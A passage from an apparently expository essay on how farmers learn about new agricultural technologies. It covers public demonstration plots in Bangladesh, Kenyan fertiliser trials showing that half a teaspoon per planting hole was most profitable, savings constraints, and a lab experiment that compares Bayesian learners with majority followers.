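Mapping a whole village's conversations is too expensive for a government to do routinely, as Beaman and colleagues acknowledge. They discuss theoretical work by Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, which finds that if one contact is enough and people talk often, training a few extra people at random does better than searching for the central ones. In Bangladesh, Kelley, Dar and colleagues (2025) gave a new rice variety to randomly chosen farmers and asked them to grow it beside an existing one, on a plot that anybody could look at. These plots raised awareness of the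 new variety, and learning about it, among other farmers in the village. People can see the results on a public plot without knowing the grower, so learning depends less on who talks to whom.

### Half a teaspoon of fertiliser

One of the puzzles behind Wolitzky's theory of cost-saving methods comes from maize farmers in western Kenya. *How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer?* (Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, 2008) reports fertiliser trials on their farms. Over six growing seasons from 2000, field workers marked out three small adjacent plots on each farm in a sample, applied fertiliser to some of the plots, left one for the farmer to plant as usual without it, and weighed the harvests.

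The official advice was to use one teaspoon of fertiliser for each maize planting hole. The Ministry of Agriculture also recommended a full package, which added hybrid seed and a second fertiliser at planting.

| What the field workers applied | Average gain in yield | Average return on the money spent | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of a teaspoon | 28% | 5% | −28% |
| Half a teaspoon | 48% | 36% | 24% |
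| One teaspoon | 63% | −11% | −17% |
| Full package | 91% | −39% | −49% |

More fertiliser always produced more maize, but only half a teaspoon was clearly profitable. By these single-season averages, a dollar spent on the first half-teaspoon brought in $1.36 of maize, and a dollar spent on the second half-teaspoon brought in about 42 cents.

This confirms that a cheaper and slightly less productive method can be better, but it doesn't show that farmers overlooked it because they misread their neighbours' harvests. The excessive amount was the official recommendation, which most farmers in the area did not follow. Only 37 percent had ever used fertiliser, and 24 percent had used any in the previous year. The more common mistake was to use none, although half a teaspoon would have raised the average farmer's net income from maize by about 15 percent.

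The high recommendation has simpler explanations than confounded learning. The advice came from experimental farms, and anyone who ranked the options by yield would choose the full package. Duflo and colleagues add that the package may be profitable for farmers who can supply other inputs that the trial plots lacked. They also valued the maize at the high price it reaches just before the next harvest, so returns would be lower for a farmer who had to sell right after harvest.

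Farmers would in any case learn slowly from harvests here. Half a teaspoon of fertiliser raised net revenue by about 9 Kenyan shillings on a plot of 30 square metres, but net revenue varied from plot to plot with a standard deviation of about 40 shillings. A farmer comparing randomly chosen fertilised and unfertilised plots would need more than a hundred of each to be 95 percent sure that the fertilised plots would have the higher average. Returns are less erratic on whole fields than on plots this small, but asking a few neighbours might still not show a farmer whether fertiliser is profitable.

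Neighbours in this area seem to have taught each other little about fertiliser. Conley and Udry report that when Duflo, Kremer and Robinson gave a random group of farmers information about its profitability, neither what neighbours had learned nor a farmer's own experience changed decisions much. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that later ran a project there, also says that fertiliser use is low partly because knowledge does not pass between farmers.

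Another reason is that farmers find it hard to save. When Duflo and colleagues offered fertiliser at full price with free delivery just after the harvest, the share of farmers using it rose by at least a third. Halving the price had about the same effect. Offering free delivery later, when the maize needed the fertiliser, had no effect. A farmer who would accept only the harvest-time offer already believes that fertiliser is worth buying, so a lack of evidence cannot have held her back.

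### Bayesians and majority followers

Researchers can rarely tell from field data how people reason, because they don't know everything a farmer has heard. In a laboratory experiment, they can track this information. Economists ran one with 665 villagers in southern India and 350 university students in Mexico. They placed participants in networks of seven and gave each person one private hint about which of two possibilities was true. In each round, participants guessed, then saw the guesses of those they were linked to before guessing again.

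The experiment compared two ways of learning. A Bayesian works out what each guess reveals about the hints behind it. A majority follower makes the guess that was most common last time among the people she can see, herself included. The two often make the same guess, so only cases where their guesses differ can distinguish them.

Suppose three friends all see one another's guesses, and each also sees the guess of one outsider. If all three start with a wrong hint, each counts three wrong guesses, including her own, against one right one, so under majority rule they never change their minds. A Bayesian would notice that the outsider can see her guess and still disagrees, round after round. She would suspect that he has evidence from elsewhere, and might adopt his view. The majority followers get stuck because they count the same opinions again in each round, as if a repeated guess were new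 evidence.

This trap also occurs in larger networks. If each hint is right five times out of seven, the probability that all three members of a given trio start out wrong is (2/7)³, or about 2.3 percent. In a society with a hundred such trios, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one is stuck.

The economists looked for the mixture of the two types that best explained the guesses, and estimated that about a tenth of the villagers and half of the students were Bayesian. Given this gap, results from university students may be a poor guide to farmers. Gars and Ward (2019) also found differences in learning among growers of hybrid rice in Bihar, in eastern India. In *Can differences in individual learning explain patterns of technology adoption?*, they argue that people clearly differ in how they learn, and that much of the research on adoption overlooks this.

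If most people follow the majority, that would be a problem for models in which newcomers know the adoption share in each state and reason from it. It would matter less for the farmers in Bala and Goyal's model or Ellison and Fudenberg's, who need only look at harvests. Majority rule might also work better in a village than in the laboratory, where each person got one hint and then saw only guesses, so no new evidence arrived. Three farmers who all plant the worse crop can see each year both what the outsider plants and what he harvests.
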